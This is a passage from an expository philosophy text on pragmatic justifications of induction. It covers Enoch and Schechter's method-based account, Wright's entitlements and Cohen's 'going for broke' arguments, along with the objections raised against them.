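Enoch and Schechter also start from Reichenbach, but they try to justify using a method instead of trusting a proposition. They take up his example of a blind man lost in the mountains, who feels his way along a path with a stick. He doesn't know where the path leads, but it is his only hope of getting out. Enoch and Schechter think our most basic ways of reasoning are similar. They hold that a person has a justification for using such a method if reason requires them to pursue some project, and

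1. they can succeed in the project by using the method, and
2. they can't succeed in it if the method is ineffective.

The second condition allows other methods to work too, as long as this one works whenever any of them does. Reason requires the projects, which include explaining the world and planning for the future. This matters because someone who needs a doubtful method for an optional project could give up the project instead. The justification is only provisional, since other considerations can outweigh it. The person doesn't have to know any of this, which is how young children can have justified beliefs.

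Their main example is inference to the best explanation, the practice of believing whichever hypothesis would best explain the evidence. They consider four objections to their account.

**One objection is that the account justifies methods only in the way that a bribe justifies a belief.** Suppose someone threatens to scramble your senses unless you adopt an absurd method. If you adopt it because of the threat, it isn't one of your basic methods, so the account doesn't apply. If you were already using it, the method still doesn't explain anything. Using it only preserves your ability to explain things by other means. A harder case involves a jealous god who gives true explanations to people who practise mystical contemplation and frustrates everyone else. Enoch and Schechter doubt that this case meets their conditions, but accept that contemplation is justified if it does.

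On Enoch and Schechter's account, justification depends on facts that people can't know about. Someone constantly deceived by a demon may reason exactly as you do, yet have no justification because their reasoning can't succeed. Enoch and Schechter admit that this is counterintuitive, but think every plausible theory has some result like it.

**The argument justifies too many rules, as Reichenbach's did.** They accept that slightly different standards for judging explanations may also be justified, but believing the third-worst explanation is not, because nobody could explain the world that way.

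One objection is that the argument would justify counter-induction for people who had always relied on it. Its defenders reply that such people fail the first condition, since they can't make successful predictions with counter-induction.

The last reply is correct only if patterns generally continue. If patterns reverse tomorrow, the counter-inductive reasoners will start to succeed and we will fail. Enoch and Schechter could appeal to externalism, as Van Cleve did, but someone worried by Hume's argument still couldn't tell whether their own method or the counter-inductive one is justified.

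Enoch and Schechter conjecture that no method is both absurd enough to count against their account and similar enough to our own to succeed. Bakshi describes a method that agrees with ours until today and then predicts the opposite. This is a difficult case for the conjecture, because Enoch and Schechter can rule the method out only by assuming that it will fail tomorrow.

### Too many last hopes

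If being someone's only hope were enough to justify a belief, a great many beliefs would be justified. Graham and Pedersen discuss a version of this objection to another of Wright's arguments, which allows people to take for granted whatever an enquiry presupposes, provided they have no reason to doubt it and checking it would only raise further presuppositions. This seems to allow someone who consults a crystal ball to take for granted that it works. Wright answers that we either have plenty of evidence that crystal balls don't work or could find independent evidence by looking. But if that evidence is a record of failed predictions, we need induction to apply it to the next prediction. Graham and Pedersen add that one can construct cases that meet Wright's conditions but in which it still seems too permissive to let people take the presupposition for granted.

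Wright acknowledges that he has no general way to distinguish genuine entitlements from prejudices. He calls this perhaps the greatest remaining challenge for his theory.

The reasoning is much less troubling when it only has to justify an action. Suppose a dying patient with no other hope finds two unlabelled bottles, one red and one blue, and has time to drink only one. Drinking from either is better than doing nothing, so the patient can pick one arbitrarily. But if a good bet justified belief, the patient could justify believing that the red bottle holds the only cure, and also that the blue one does. Induction and counter-induction are like the two bottles when the only alternative is to ignore the past.

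### When desperate arguments are strong

In *Going For Broke*, the philosopher Daniel Cohen asks when it's reasonable to argue "it's this or nothing". One of his examples is a bridge player who can win only if the opponent on her right holds the king of trumps. The bidding suggests that the king is on her left, but she plays as if it were on her right. This is a good strategy if the game is otherwise lost, no other strategy could win, and losing by more tricks would be no worse. It also helps that she can act on the assumption without believing it.

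Cohen thinks induction meets only some of these conditions. It lacks urgency, because philosophers have discussed the problem for centuries and can go on doing so. This is true of the theoretical question, but people still have to eat today. That need gives them a reason to act now, but they can decide what to believe later.

Induction is also not the only possible strategy. The bridge player can answer any objection by pointing out that no other strategy could work. Reichenbach can't say this about induction, because he claims only that it will work if anything does. Some other method might work better in every world where induction works at all.

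Cohen thinks induction meets the condition about losing, but the gamblers lost different amounts on the same fair coin, which is a reason to disagree.

The remaining condition is that a person can act without believing. Cohen contrasts the bridge player with an alcoholic who has lost almost everything and joins Alcoholics Anonymous as a last resort. The programme requires her to surrender to a higher power. She can't do this while privately doubting that there is one, because surrendering includes believing.

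For Cohen, a good bet can justify believing in induction, but only in a weak sense of "belief". Reichenbach comes close to treating belief as a readiness to act, so his follower can't sincerely claim to act on induction without believing in it. But for the same reason, this belief involves less commitment than the alcoholic's faith. Cohen describes it as accepting a guide to action "at least on a trial basis". A good bet can justify believing in this sense that the next loaf will nourish us, but it doesn't justify being so confident that we would be astonished if the loaf didn't.
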